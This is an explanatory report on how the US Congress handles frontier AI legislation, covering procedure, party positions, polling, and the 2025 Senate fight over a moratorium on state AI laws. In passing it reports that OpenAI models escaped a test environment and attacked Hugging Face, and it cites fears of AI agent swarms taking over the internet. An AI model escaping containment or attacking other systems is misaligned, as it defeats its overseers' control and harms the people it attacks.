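# Bipartisan politics of AI safety in the US Congress and the push for a special session on AI

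## How does Congress pass a law on AI, and who can stop one?

Since 2023, Republicans and Democrats in the United States Congress have tried to write federal rules for frontier artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each bill sets its own thresholds for which models it covers. Sponsors are mostly concerned with catastrophic risk, which bills define differently but which generally means the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage, including through weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. Sponsors also have to settle preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, because states have begun to pass their own AI laws.

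The effort drew wide attention in September 2026, after OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and infiltrated another company's site, and a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic quit the industry with a public warning. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman from Florida, called for a special session on AI. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, warned against emergency action. The House had many AI proposals by then, some of them bipartisan, but none looked close to becoming law, according to *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, a report by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times. Part of the reason is disagreement about AI, and part is procedure, which lets a small number of people stop a bill, often without a vote.

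### Who held power in the 119th Congress

Congress has two chambers. The House of Representatives has 435 voting members, who are elected every two years, and the Senate has 100, who serve six-year terms. The 119th Congress runs from January 2025 to January 2027. Republicans hold both chambers and, with Donald Trump, the presidency.

The Republican majority in the House was thin from the start. The Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025) lists 219 Republicans and 215 Democrats as voting members on opening day, with one seat vacant. By late October 2026, the House Press Gallery's *Party Breakdown* showed 218 Republicans, 214 Democrats, one independent and two vacancies. If everyone voted and the independent sided with the Democrats, Republican leaders could lose only one of their own members and still win.

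Republicans held 53 Senate seats, and Democrats and the two independents who sit with them held 47. AAHKS's *119th Congress Leadership & Key Committee Reference* (2026), a surgeons' association directory, still listed John Thune of South Dakota as majority leader in August 2026. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 but do not take control until January 2027. They won at least 259 House seats, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026).

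### The path of one bill

Suppose a Republican and a Democrat in the House write a bill that would make companies test frontier models for catastrophic risks and report the results to a federal agency. Any member may introduce a bill, so nobody can stop them yet. The steps below come from *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress.

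The Speaker, on the advice of the House's nonpartisan parliamentarian, sends the bill to the committee or committees that cover its subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can work on, and the chair, always a member of the majority party, chooses which ones to take up. **A committee chair** who dislikes the bill can stop it by leaving it off the agenda. A willing chair may hold a hearing, where witnesses testify, and then a markup, where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full House. Only the markup moves the bill forward. A committee can approve a bill without a hearing, and it can hold a hearing, even one with a famous chief executive as a witness, without intending to approve anything.

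After the committee approves the bill, it goes on a calendar, but many bills never reach the floor. **The Speaker** and the other majority leaders largely decide which ones do. For most bills they use suspension of the rules, which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires the support of two-thirds of those voting. Otherwise they ask the Rules Committee, where the majority party outnumbers the minority nine to four, to write terms of debate for the bill. The House votes on those terms and then on the bill, and each vote requires only a simple majority. If the Speaker opposes a bill, its supporters can try a discharge petition, which forces the bill toward the floor once 218 members sign the petition. In a Republican House, though, any Republican who signs one publicly defies the party's leaders.

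Even if Johnson wants the bill and the House passes it, Thune could let it sit, because the **majority leader** normally proposes what the Senate takes up. If he tried to bring it up, it could face a filibuster, the practice under which most bills need 60 of 100 votes to reach a final vote. The filibuster exists because Senate rules set no time limit on most debates and don't let a simple majority impose one. To end debate, 16 senators must sign a motion (called cloture), and two session days later three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 senators, must vote for it. **Forty-one senators** can therefore block a bill that the other 59 support, and they rarely need to give long speeches because the threat of delay is usually enough.

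Even a bill with 60 votes takes Senate floor time. The majority leader may need one cloture vote to bring the bill up and another to move it to a final vote. If the second succeeds, senators can debate for up to 30 more hours. A leader with nominations and spending bills waiting may decide that an AI bill would take too long.

Senators avoid that delay by using unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a recorded vote unless somebody objects. **One senator** can block this shortcut. The leader can still go through cloture, but if he won't spend a week on the bill, the objection effectively stops it. A senator can also tell the leader privately that they will object. If the leader then never asks for unanimous consent, the senator is said to have placed a "hold" on the bill.

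The House and Senate must pass identical text. If senators change a House bill, the chambers either send versions back and forth or appoint a conference committee to negotiate a single version. The compromise can face another filibuster in the Senate.

Then the bill goes to **the President**, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If he does neither, it becomes law without his signature, except in certain cases when Congress has adjourned. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. Overrides are rare, so lawmakers usually accommodate the President while writing the bill, and his opposition can change or kill it long before it reaches his desk. A bill also dies if it has not become law when its two-year Congress ends, and its sponsors then have to introduce it again.

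The table applies these thresholds to the membership of Congress in late October 2026, assuming everyone votes. The last column shows how many more votes a bill would need if every Democrat and, in the Senate, both independents supported it.

| Step | Threshold | Further votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| House passage by simple majority | 217 of 433 | 3 |
| House discharge petition | 218 signatures | 4 |
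| House passage under suspension of the rules | 289 of 433 | 75 |
| Senate vote to end debate | 60 of 100 | 13 |
| Senate passage after debate ends | 51 of 100 | 4 |
| Senate passage by unanimous consent | no objection | none, but all 53 Republicans must stay silent |
| Override of a veto | 289 in the House, 67 in the Senate | 75 and 20 |

A handful of dissenting Republicans could have given an AI bill a House majority, but they could not easily have forced a vote on it, and passing it in the Senate would have taken more than a handful. The number of Republicans needed would probably be higher still, because Democrats disagree about how far to go.

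### Why AI bills fall between committees

Most bills fall under one committee's jurisdiction, but AI bills often fall under several, as the imaginary bill does. The House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee handle testing methods and technical standards. House Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce handle duties on companies that sell to the public. If the sponsors let injured people sue a developer, the Judiciary committees can also claim jurisdiction. The Homeland Security committees have an interest in a section on AI-enabled cyberattacks against power grids, and the Armed Services committees handle anything about military systems.

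The House and Senate differ in how they handle a bill that falls under several committees. The Speaker refers a House bill to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it. One committee takes the lead, but each works only on its own portion, so a broad AI bill may need the cooperation of several chairs. The Senate almost always sends a bill to the one committee whose subject predominates. This is simpler, but it gives a single chair a lot of power over the bill, and it gives sponsors a reason to draft the bill so that it goes to a friendly committee.

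Members of Congress have known for years that AI does not fit within one committee's jurisdiction. The law firm Orrick's *Senators release roadmap for federal AI policy* (2024) describes a group of senators who held forums for the whole chamber partly for that reason. In February 2025, FedScoop's *California Republican looks to codify NAIRR, establish select committee on AI* reported that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and former co-chair of a House task force on AI, was pushing for a select committee on AI and said that existing committees were resisting. A new committee could take work and influence from the old ones, which may explain the resistance. Obernolte would have settled for a working group, so long as some "nucleus" of members was responsible for AI. In September 2026, The Straits Times still described responsibility for AI as scattered across committees that rarely act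 together.

### Why sponsors look to must-pass bills

Even a modest AI bill can fail on its own. The CREATE AI Act would have given a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers a permanent basis in law. Committees in both chambers approved it in the 2023–2024 Congress, but it never became law. Obernolte told FedScoop that colleagues had feared taxpayers would pay for the computing, though he said industry would donate the vast majority of it. A bill that places duties on AI companies has more opponents to get past than a bill like this one, which supports research.

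Must-pass bills are therefore appealing, because Congress is expected to enact them each year and members attach other measures to them. The standard example is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. Government funding is similar, because a shutdown follows if Congress fails to provide it. ABC News' *Congress returns for crowded lame-duck session* (2026) listed both on the agenda for the session between the November election and the new Congress in January.

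An AI provision inside the NDAA needs no floor time of its own and no separate 60 votes on final passage. A President can stop it only by vetoing the whole defense bill. Senate rules make it easier to attach such a provision, because amendments there usually don't have to relate to the bill's subject. The House does require amendments to stay on the subject, but its Rules Committee can waive that requirement.

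The Armed Services committees write the NDAA, and the senior members who negotiate the final version can drop a provision that one chamber has already approved. If they produce a conference report, nobody can amend it on the floor, so a member who wanted the dropped provision must either accept the bill without it or vote against the whole bill. Members can try to use the NDAA to block state AI laws as well as to regulate AI.

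### What Congress produced in 2023 and 2024

Members of both parties made four prominent attempts to address AI before the 119th Congress began. None led to a law governing frontier models.

The first was a hearing on May 16, 2023, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, officially recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a US or global agency to license the most powerful AI systems, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). The law firm Pillsbury named four senators who supported a federal AI agency: the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, and the Republican Lindsey Graham. The idea had support from both parties, but four senators are far short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster.

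That September the subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, published a framework based on licensing by an independent oversight body. The framework also called for private lawsuits and export controls, according to Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year. The framework was an outline for a bill, and it did not lead to a licensing law.

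Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, tried to educate the whole Senate first. In the fall of 2023, he and three other senators, the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich, convened nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" with more than 150 experts. They released a 31-page road map on May 15, 2024. The Hill's *Schumer releases long-awaited AI roadmap* reported that they urged at least $32 billion for nondefense AI innovation and asked for little specific regulation. The Washington Times (2024) noted that they proposed no legislation of their own and left individual bills to the committees, the same ones that divide jurisdiction over AI. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) described a mostly critical reception, with some praise from industry. Schumer controlled the Senate's agenda and had Republican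 partners but still did not produce a frontier AI bill, which suggests that scheduling is not the only obstacle.

In the House, Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, each appointed twelve members to a task force led by Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The task force delivered its principles and recommendations in a report on December 17, 2024. In *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), published by Jeffries' office, Johnson thanked the members for giving Congress a better understanding of the technology, and Lieu called the report "only the first step." By September 2026, leaders of both parties had shown little interest in the report or in later bipartisan proposals, NPR reported in NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*.

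## Where do Republicans and Democrats stand on regulating frontier AI?

In September 2026, prominent politicians took positions ranging from no new federal rules to a ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks). Republicans were mostly closer to no new rules and Democrats to a ban, but some members of both parties wanted the government to test frontier models. The table orders the positions by how much each would require of a company developing a frontier model.

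| Position | Prominent holders | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| No new federal rules | President Trump | Nothing new by law, though the administration could still step in |
| Self-regulation | Speaker Johnson; David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar | Set its own safety rules and keep to them |
| Industry-led standards, some of them later put into law | Sen. Thom Tillis (R) | Follow rules that the industry wrote, with consequences for breaking them |
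| Federal testing and reporting duties | Sens. Amy Klobuchar and Maria Cantwell (D); House Democratic leader Jeffries; with a lighter touch, Senate majority leader Thune (R) | Guard against catastrophic risks and answer to the federal government |
| Ban on superintelligence, with a pause in Sanders's version | Sen. Bernie Sanders (I); Rep. Greg Casar (D) | Never build superintelligence, and under a pause stop advanced work until federal safety rules exist |

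### Trump, Johnson and self-regulation

On September 14, Trump posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and that the only control AI needs is a strong and smart president. Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* (2026) reported his reasons, which were mainly economic and strategic. He wrote that the United States was leading every other country "by a lot," warned against killing "the Golden Goose," and said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. He also mocked the AI executives who were asking for regulation that he thought would bankrupt them. Vice President JD Vance distrusted the same executives and compared their requests to a "Trojan horse."

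Trump accepted some government control of AI but rejected a role for Congress. He insisted that he alone should have the authority to regulate AI, according to *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026). In one post he claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, though CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) noted that it was unclear which rules he meant. He also claimed to have stopped Anthropic from doing bad things, and his government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. He had issued an executive order on AI oversight in June, and in August the government introduced a voluntary security review for new models.

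Johnson was milder. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* reports him saying that Trump was calling one prediction a hoax, namely that everyone would be dead in ten years. Johnson called AI "serious" but said that the companies "can self-police" and should slow down if they want to. He thought Congress was badly placed to decide for them because its members do not work in the frontier labs and legislatures tend to respond with red tape. Still, he had not ruled out a law, since he said on September 14 that "we may need to do something."

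Sacks put the case for self-regulation more bluntly, telling AI companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to be responsible, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported. This is a fair point about a company acting alone, but it is less convincing about competitors agreeing to slow down together, because antitrust law may prevent them. One proposal in Congress would waive antitrust law so that companies could coordinate on safety standards.

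Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, rejected the "hoax" label. He wanted the industry to start "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate itself and what consequences companies should face for breaking its rules. Congress could then "codify some of them," he said in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Unlike Johnson, he expected self-regulation to need some legal backing.

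### Thune's break with Trump and its limits

Thune disagreed with Trump about whether Congress has any role. On September 14, his first day back from a five-week break, he said that "Congress has a job to do" and that guardrails on frontier models "make sense to me." Two days earlier he had spoken with Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, about a bill that would require frontier developers to guard against catastrophic risks and submit to federal oversight. He was working to reintroduce it with Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, which Thune used to chair. The bill builds on one that Thune and Klobuchar got through the committee in the previous Congress.

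Thune could schedule a vote on such a bill himself, but he wanted a "light touch" and complained that some people always describe the worst case. *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, reported that he blamed Democrats for holding the bill up and accused them of trying to politicize the issue. His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, did not think any AI proposal was close to a vote. Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on September 15. Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by September 29, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not manage to introduce a bill before the election.

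Other Republicans besides Thune departed from Trump's line. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took AI risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). That does not mean they would vote to regulate AI. On September 16, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass a bill requiring a kill switch, a means of shutting down an AI system. A single objection, from fellow Republican Rand Paul of Kentucky, stopped it. Paul told reporters afterwards that regulating a whole industry in a single day would be "crazy," RedState reported. Kennedy saw "no appetite in my caucus" for regulation.

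Republicans therefore disagreed openly about whether the danger was real, but fewer of them disagreed with Trump about what to do next.

### The China argument

The most common Republican argument against new rules is about China. Johnson told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China," and Trump's version was "whoever wins AI wins." Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

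1. Federal rules would slow American AI companies.
2. Chinese companies would not slow down.
3. China would therefore catch up with the United States or overtake it.
4. The country that leads in AI gains a security advantage over the other.
5. Federal rules would therefore make Americans less safe.

The argument that regulation would slow AI companies is much stronger against a pause than against a testing rule. Johnson said that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI," and a moratorium would slow companies by definition, but most of the bipartisan bills do not include one. The Republican Josh Hawley said that his bill with Richard Blumenthal would put "a little more process" around testing that the administration was already doing informally. If companies already go through such tests, requiring them by law should add little delay, though a strict licensing system could add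 a lot. Neither Johnson nor Trump estimated the delay in the statements that CBS News and Roll Call reported, so the dispute continues without much evidence on either side.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents and graded how far the two countries' positions converged. It found areas of strong and moderate overlap in both the risks they describe and the ways they propose to govern AI, and identified these as the best subjects for talks. This is evidence against the idea that China ignores AI risk. It doesn't show whether Chinese companies would slow down if American ones did, since a government can publish safety documents and still race to develop AI.

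Supporters of a slowdown also reply that diplomacy could change China's behavior, which Johnson treats as fixed. Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants agreements like those that limited the spread of nuclear weapons during the Cold War. OpenAI's Sam Altman accepted that slowing down would have some downside for American companies but thought it worthwhile, and he asked the government to help with international coordination. Neither reply shows that China would agree or that anyone could verify an agreement.

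Trump's claim that the United States leads China by a lot weakens the third step. If he is right, a few weeks of testing are unlikely to give China the lead, though a pause of several years might.

Democrats and Republicans both tend to agree that the US should keep its advantage over China in AI, but they dispute how. The Democrat Ted Lieu talks about balancing guardrails against innovation in a race with China, and some of his colleagues worry about falling behind. Security hawks in both parties emphasize the advanced chips that companies need to train and run frontier models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that members of both parties pushed that month for stricter controls on chip exports in the annual defense bill. They also criticized how the Trump administration had policed sales to China. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company and major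 customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, faced allegations that it had helped provide restricted chips to China.

Export controls slow China directly, so a China hawk who trusts them has less reason to fear modest safety rules at home. But a member can support tight chip controls and still oppose safety rules at home. The November push is therefore evidence that Republicans were unhappy with Trump's China policy, but only weak evidence that they would regulate American developers.

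Another security reply is that an American model that escapes control is itself a threat. In July, the escaped OpenAI models attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both called such fears excessive. Schumer asked for a classified briefing on frontier testing, AI-enabled cyberattacks and Chinese access to chips. Thune said the United States was "in a race with China," but he also wanted to make sure "the more advanced threats can be mitigated."

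### How far Democrats would go

Democratic leaders broadly agreed that companies should not police themselves. Cantwell, a Washington senator and the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, told the Senate on September 15 that Republicans should stop saying the industry can do what it wants. In early December, after senators had questioned Huang about Chinese access to Nvidia's chips, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts said his conduct showed why executives could not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. Democrats agreed much less about what should replace self-regulation.

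Sanders and Casar would go furthest. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar said their proposal would ban superintelligence, set up a federal agency to monitor powerful AI at every stage of its development, and seek international agreements. Sanders also wants to pause AI development until federal safety rules exist. Casar described superintelligence as AI that humans can no longer control or turn off. That helps explain why he would ban it instead of testing it, since discovering that such a system is dangerous would be little use once it was running. The definition also makes the ban hard to apply, because developers may not know in advance which model will meet it.

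Other Democrats campaigned on similar ideas. Abdul El-Sayed, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, called for a pause on frontier research. William Lawrence, who won a US House seat in Michigan in November, had called for a pause on AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Jeffries used some of the same language without adopting the policy. He said that Congress needed to act immediately and talked about "slowing things down." But as an example of his party's work, he cited Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who sponsored a bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte. The bill would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, including information on whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but a company could comply and keep training larger models.

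Even the Democrats who preferred testing and reporting rules disagreed about how much to give up for Republican support. Klobuchar was negotiating with Thune and Cruz, and any bill would need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. Cantwell had given feedback on the bill but was not part of the talks in mid-September. She opposed light-touch regulation, wanted independent testing, and did not want a weak federal standard to displace state laws.

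Trahan's bill drew a similar objection because it would also override state laws on AI development for three years. Lieu praised her and Obernolte for their draft in July but would have preferred a federal minimum that states could exceed, according to his office's *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026). Trahan told an audience in September that her bill should "just be the start." Her Democratic critics see a risk that Congress will pass the bill, stop the states from acting, and never take the next step.

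The November victory did not settle these differences. In WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, John Hickenlooper of Colorado listed his priorities as strong third-party evaluation, national security and clear rules for holding companies accountable, but did not include a pause.

### How large is the party gap?

NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* (Anusha Mathur, June 2026) is the broadest attempt to sort members of Congress by their views on AI. Mathur collected public statements and AI bills for 256 members and labeled each member generally positive toward AI, generally critical or mixed. (Her party totals of 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents add up to 255.) She labeled nearly 70 percent of these Republicans positive and fewer than 15 percent critical. She labeled nearly 60 percent of these Democrats critical and fewer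 than 15 percent positive.

The gap is large, but the data cover less than half of Congress, and Mathur acknowledged that her sorting was subjective. She emailed every member to check the labels, got ten interviews and 38 further statements, and changed some labels in response. Her first version had a dozen more Democrats in the critical group. Their staff objected that "critical" was too simple, while the only Republican office to ask for a change wanted a more positive label. The figures therefore partly measure how members want voters and donors to see them.

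A member's general attitude to AI is also distinct from their position on frontier regulation. Mathur counted support for faster AI infrastructure permits as a positive attitude, but a senator can want both faster permits and mandatory safety tests. Several Republicans told her they wanted less regulation, though none she talked to wanted no regulation.

The lead sponsors of frontier AI proposals look far more bipartisan than Mathur's averages. Obernolte worked with Trahan, Hawley with Blumenthal, Thune with Klobuchar, and Lieu with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, on a House kill-switch bill. Sanders and Casar are the exception, with no Republican lead partner. However, sponsors seek a partner from the other party because they need one, and one willing Republican is weak evidence of where the other 270 stand. Floor votes do not settle the question either. The Take It Down Act passed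 409 to 2, but it deals with the publication of nonconsensual intimate images. Paul's objection to Kennedy's bill meant that no other senator had to take a recorded position.

Surveys of state and local officials covered regulation more directly, although they are older and did not focus on frontier models. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a December 2021 survey of state legislators. The survey was sent to 7,355 legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states responded. About 65 percent of respondents said it was better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Similar shares of Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (70 percent) considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern.

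Republicans and Democrats disagreed about what the government should do. Among Democrats, 67 percent favored formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Most Republicans (53 percent) preferred less formal oversight, and only 8 percent chose industry self-regulation, the position Johnson took in 2026. The sample included roughly 43 Democrats, so the exact percentages are imprecise. Because the response rate was about 2 percent, legislators already interested in AI may also be overrepresented.

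*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) used larger samples: 524 county, municipal and township officials in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 in 2023, after it. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats, so the party gap shrank from 32 points to 16. Officials from the two parties again had similar expectations about AI's effects but disagreed more about policy. These officials were not members of Congress, and they answered before Trump returned to office and made opposition to strict AI rules his party's position.

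State legislative records also show Democrats doing more to regulate AI. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson et al., 2024) found that Democrats and liberal lawmakers were more likely to support bills that set consumer-protection requirements for AI. Of 260 state AI measures introduced in 2025, Democrats sponsored 173, Republicans sponsored 84, and three were bipartisan, according to Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI*.

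Democrats have not always been the more skeptical party. Heonuk Ha of the University of Michigan studied AI bills in Congress and found Democrats more active and more positive in promoting AI, according to the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*. Members of Congress told Mathur that the issue had been much less partisan a few years earlier, and Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, blamed Trump's hands-off approach for setting Congress back.

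Another explanation, from Jacobson and her colleagues, is that legislators agree on mild rules first and then divide over stronger ones. In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties supported a law requiring employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment requiring certain employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires, even though it had no enforcement provisions. If members of Congress behave the same way, Republicans who accept published safety frameworks may not accept mandatory outside audits or a federal power to shut down a model.

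## Why did the fight over state AI laws divide Republicans?

Republican dissent on AI first appeared in a recorded vote on July 1, 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. The moratorium would have discouraged or stopped states from enforcing their own AI rules for up to ten years. It divided Republicans because many of them want both lighter regulation of business and more power for the states, and they had to choose between the two.

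After the vote, Trump and Republican leaders tried to override state AI laws through the annual defense bill, an executive order, a proposal to Congress and a federal agency. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed an override.

### How a ban on state laws got into the budget bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed the moratorium on state AI laws in 2024. Ted Cruz raised the idea at a Senate hearing in May 2025, and House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's package of tax and spending cuts. Few people noticed at first. Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the moratorium.

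The budget bill was an attractive vehicle for the ban because Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority, so Democrats could not filibuster it. However, the Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions that are mainly about other policy out of reconciliation bills, and a plain ban on state laws would probably have broken it. Cruz therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. His version offered states a share of $500 million through BEAD, the federal program that pays for broadband networks, and any state that took the money would have to leave AI unregulated for ten years. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, concluded that this version complied, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*.

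In principle, a state could keep its AI laws by turning down the money. Split equally among 50 states, $500 million is only $10 million each. But The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, argued that a loophole put the program's entire $42 billion at risk. That would be about $840 million per state, an amount few governors could have refused.

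Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the provision. The governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote that they supported Trump's bill and his goal of American AI dominance but not a measure that took away states' power to protect their citizens. The most outspoken Republican opponents in the Senate were Josh Hawley, Rand Paul, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. An amendment to remove the moratorium needed only a simple majority, and the votes of those four and all 47 members of the Democratic caucus would total 51.

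### Blackburn's reversal

Cruz could therefore have changed the result by winning over one of the four. Over the last weekend of June, he reached a deal with Blackburn. The deal cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted some state laws, including those on child safety online and on the use of a person's voice or likeness. The second exemption was for Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

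To be exempt, a state law had to be "generally applicable" and had to address AI without placing an "undue or disproportionate burden" on it. Critics called this language vague and expected many lawsuits, according to Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025). In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, Cantwell argued that the exemptions would protect very little. For example, a law that makes chatbots tell users they are not human applies only to AI, so it is not generally applicable. She also expected social media companies to call almost any child-safety rule an undue burden.

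Cantwell wanted to defeat the deal, so she had reason to read its text as broadly as she could. But her point about general applicability is hard to rebut, because states often write AI laws to address something that only AI does.

Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday, June 30, and joined Cantwell that night in proposing to remove the whole moratorium. She said in a statement that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (quoted in Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*).

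Accounts differ on why Blackburn changed her mind. Woolf reported that Steve Bannon, the podcaster and former Trump aide, and others had contacted her office in outrage. Cruz also blamed "outside interests." Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) put more weight on her support for Tennessee's AI laws and her long effort to pass a federal law on children's online safety. These explanations are compatible, because Blackburn had written to Thune against the moratorium the week before and the pressure may have pushed her back to that position.

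Blackburn did not oppose preemption in principle, but her statement said that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy. In an opinion piece a week later, *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children* (Blackburn, 2025), she described states as testing different approaches from which Congress could later choose the best. Her dispute with Cruz was therefore partly about timing, since he wanted to stop the states before Congress had written a national standard and she wanted the standard first.

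### Why 99 to 1 overstates the agreement

Senators voted on the amendment after 4 a.m. on July 1, during an overnight session on the budget bill. Cruz suggested a voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a recorded one, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). Cruz then voted to remove his own provision.

Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the whole budget bill, cast the only Senate vote against removing the moratorium. The blog post *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* attributed his vote to a general refusal to support any amendment, so even that vote may have had little to do with AI.

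The outcome had looked much closer that night. After Blackburn withdrew from the deal, the journalist Diego Areas Munhoz counted three likely Republican votes against the moratorium, in a message quoted in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*. Those three and 47 Democrats would have produced a tie, which defeats an amendment. The conservative activist Mike Davis replied that there were already more than three.

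People on both sides thought the moratorium could have survived. Cruz said his compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it. Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, who opposed the moratorium, said that only hours earlier it had looked as though it might survive (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

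One explanation for the final margin is that senators saw the moratorium would lose and didn't want to be on record supporting it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Woolf that everyone "sort of realised that the votes weren't there." The technology policy analyst Neil Chilson offers another explanation, that senators arranged a nearly unanimous vote to save face. If either explanation is right, many of the 52 Republicans who voted to remove the moratorium were accepting a defeat. The vote is therefore good evidence that Cruz lacked a majority, but not of how many Republicans would have opposed him if their own votes had decided the matter.

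Republicans also did not have to defy Trump publicly. Cruz said Trump had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement," but Trump had said nothing specific in public about the moratorium. Davis said he had texted Trump, urging him to stay neutral, despite pressure from Cruz, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House AI adviser David Sacks. The White House then endorsed the bill without the moratorium. The Senate passed it 51 to 50 with Vice President Vance's vote, the House passed it 218 to 214, and Trump signed it on July 4.

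The vote is even weaker evidence of senators' views on frontier AI. According to *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, hardly anyone in the public debate mentioned catastrophic risk. Republican opponents of the moratorium talked about children, musicians, privacy and bias against conservatives. A senator could vote to protect Tennessee's singers without wanting the government to test frontier models.

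### From the defense bill to the courts

Supporters of preemption kept pushing for it after the vote. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working on it. On November 18, 2025, Trump called on Republicans to put a ban on state AI regulation into the NDAA, the must-pass defense bill, or pass it separately. House majority leader Steve Scalise said the same day that his party was considering language for the defense bill, according to Common Dreams (2025).

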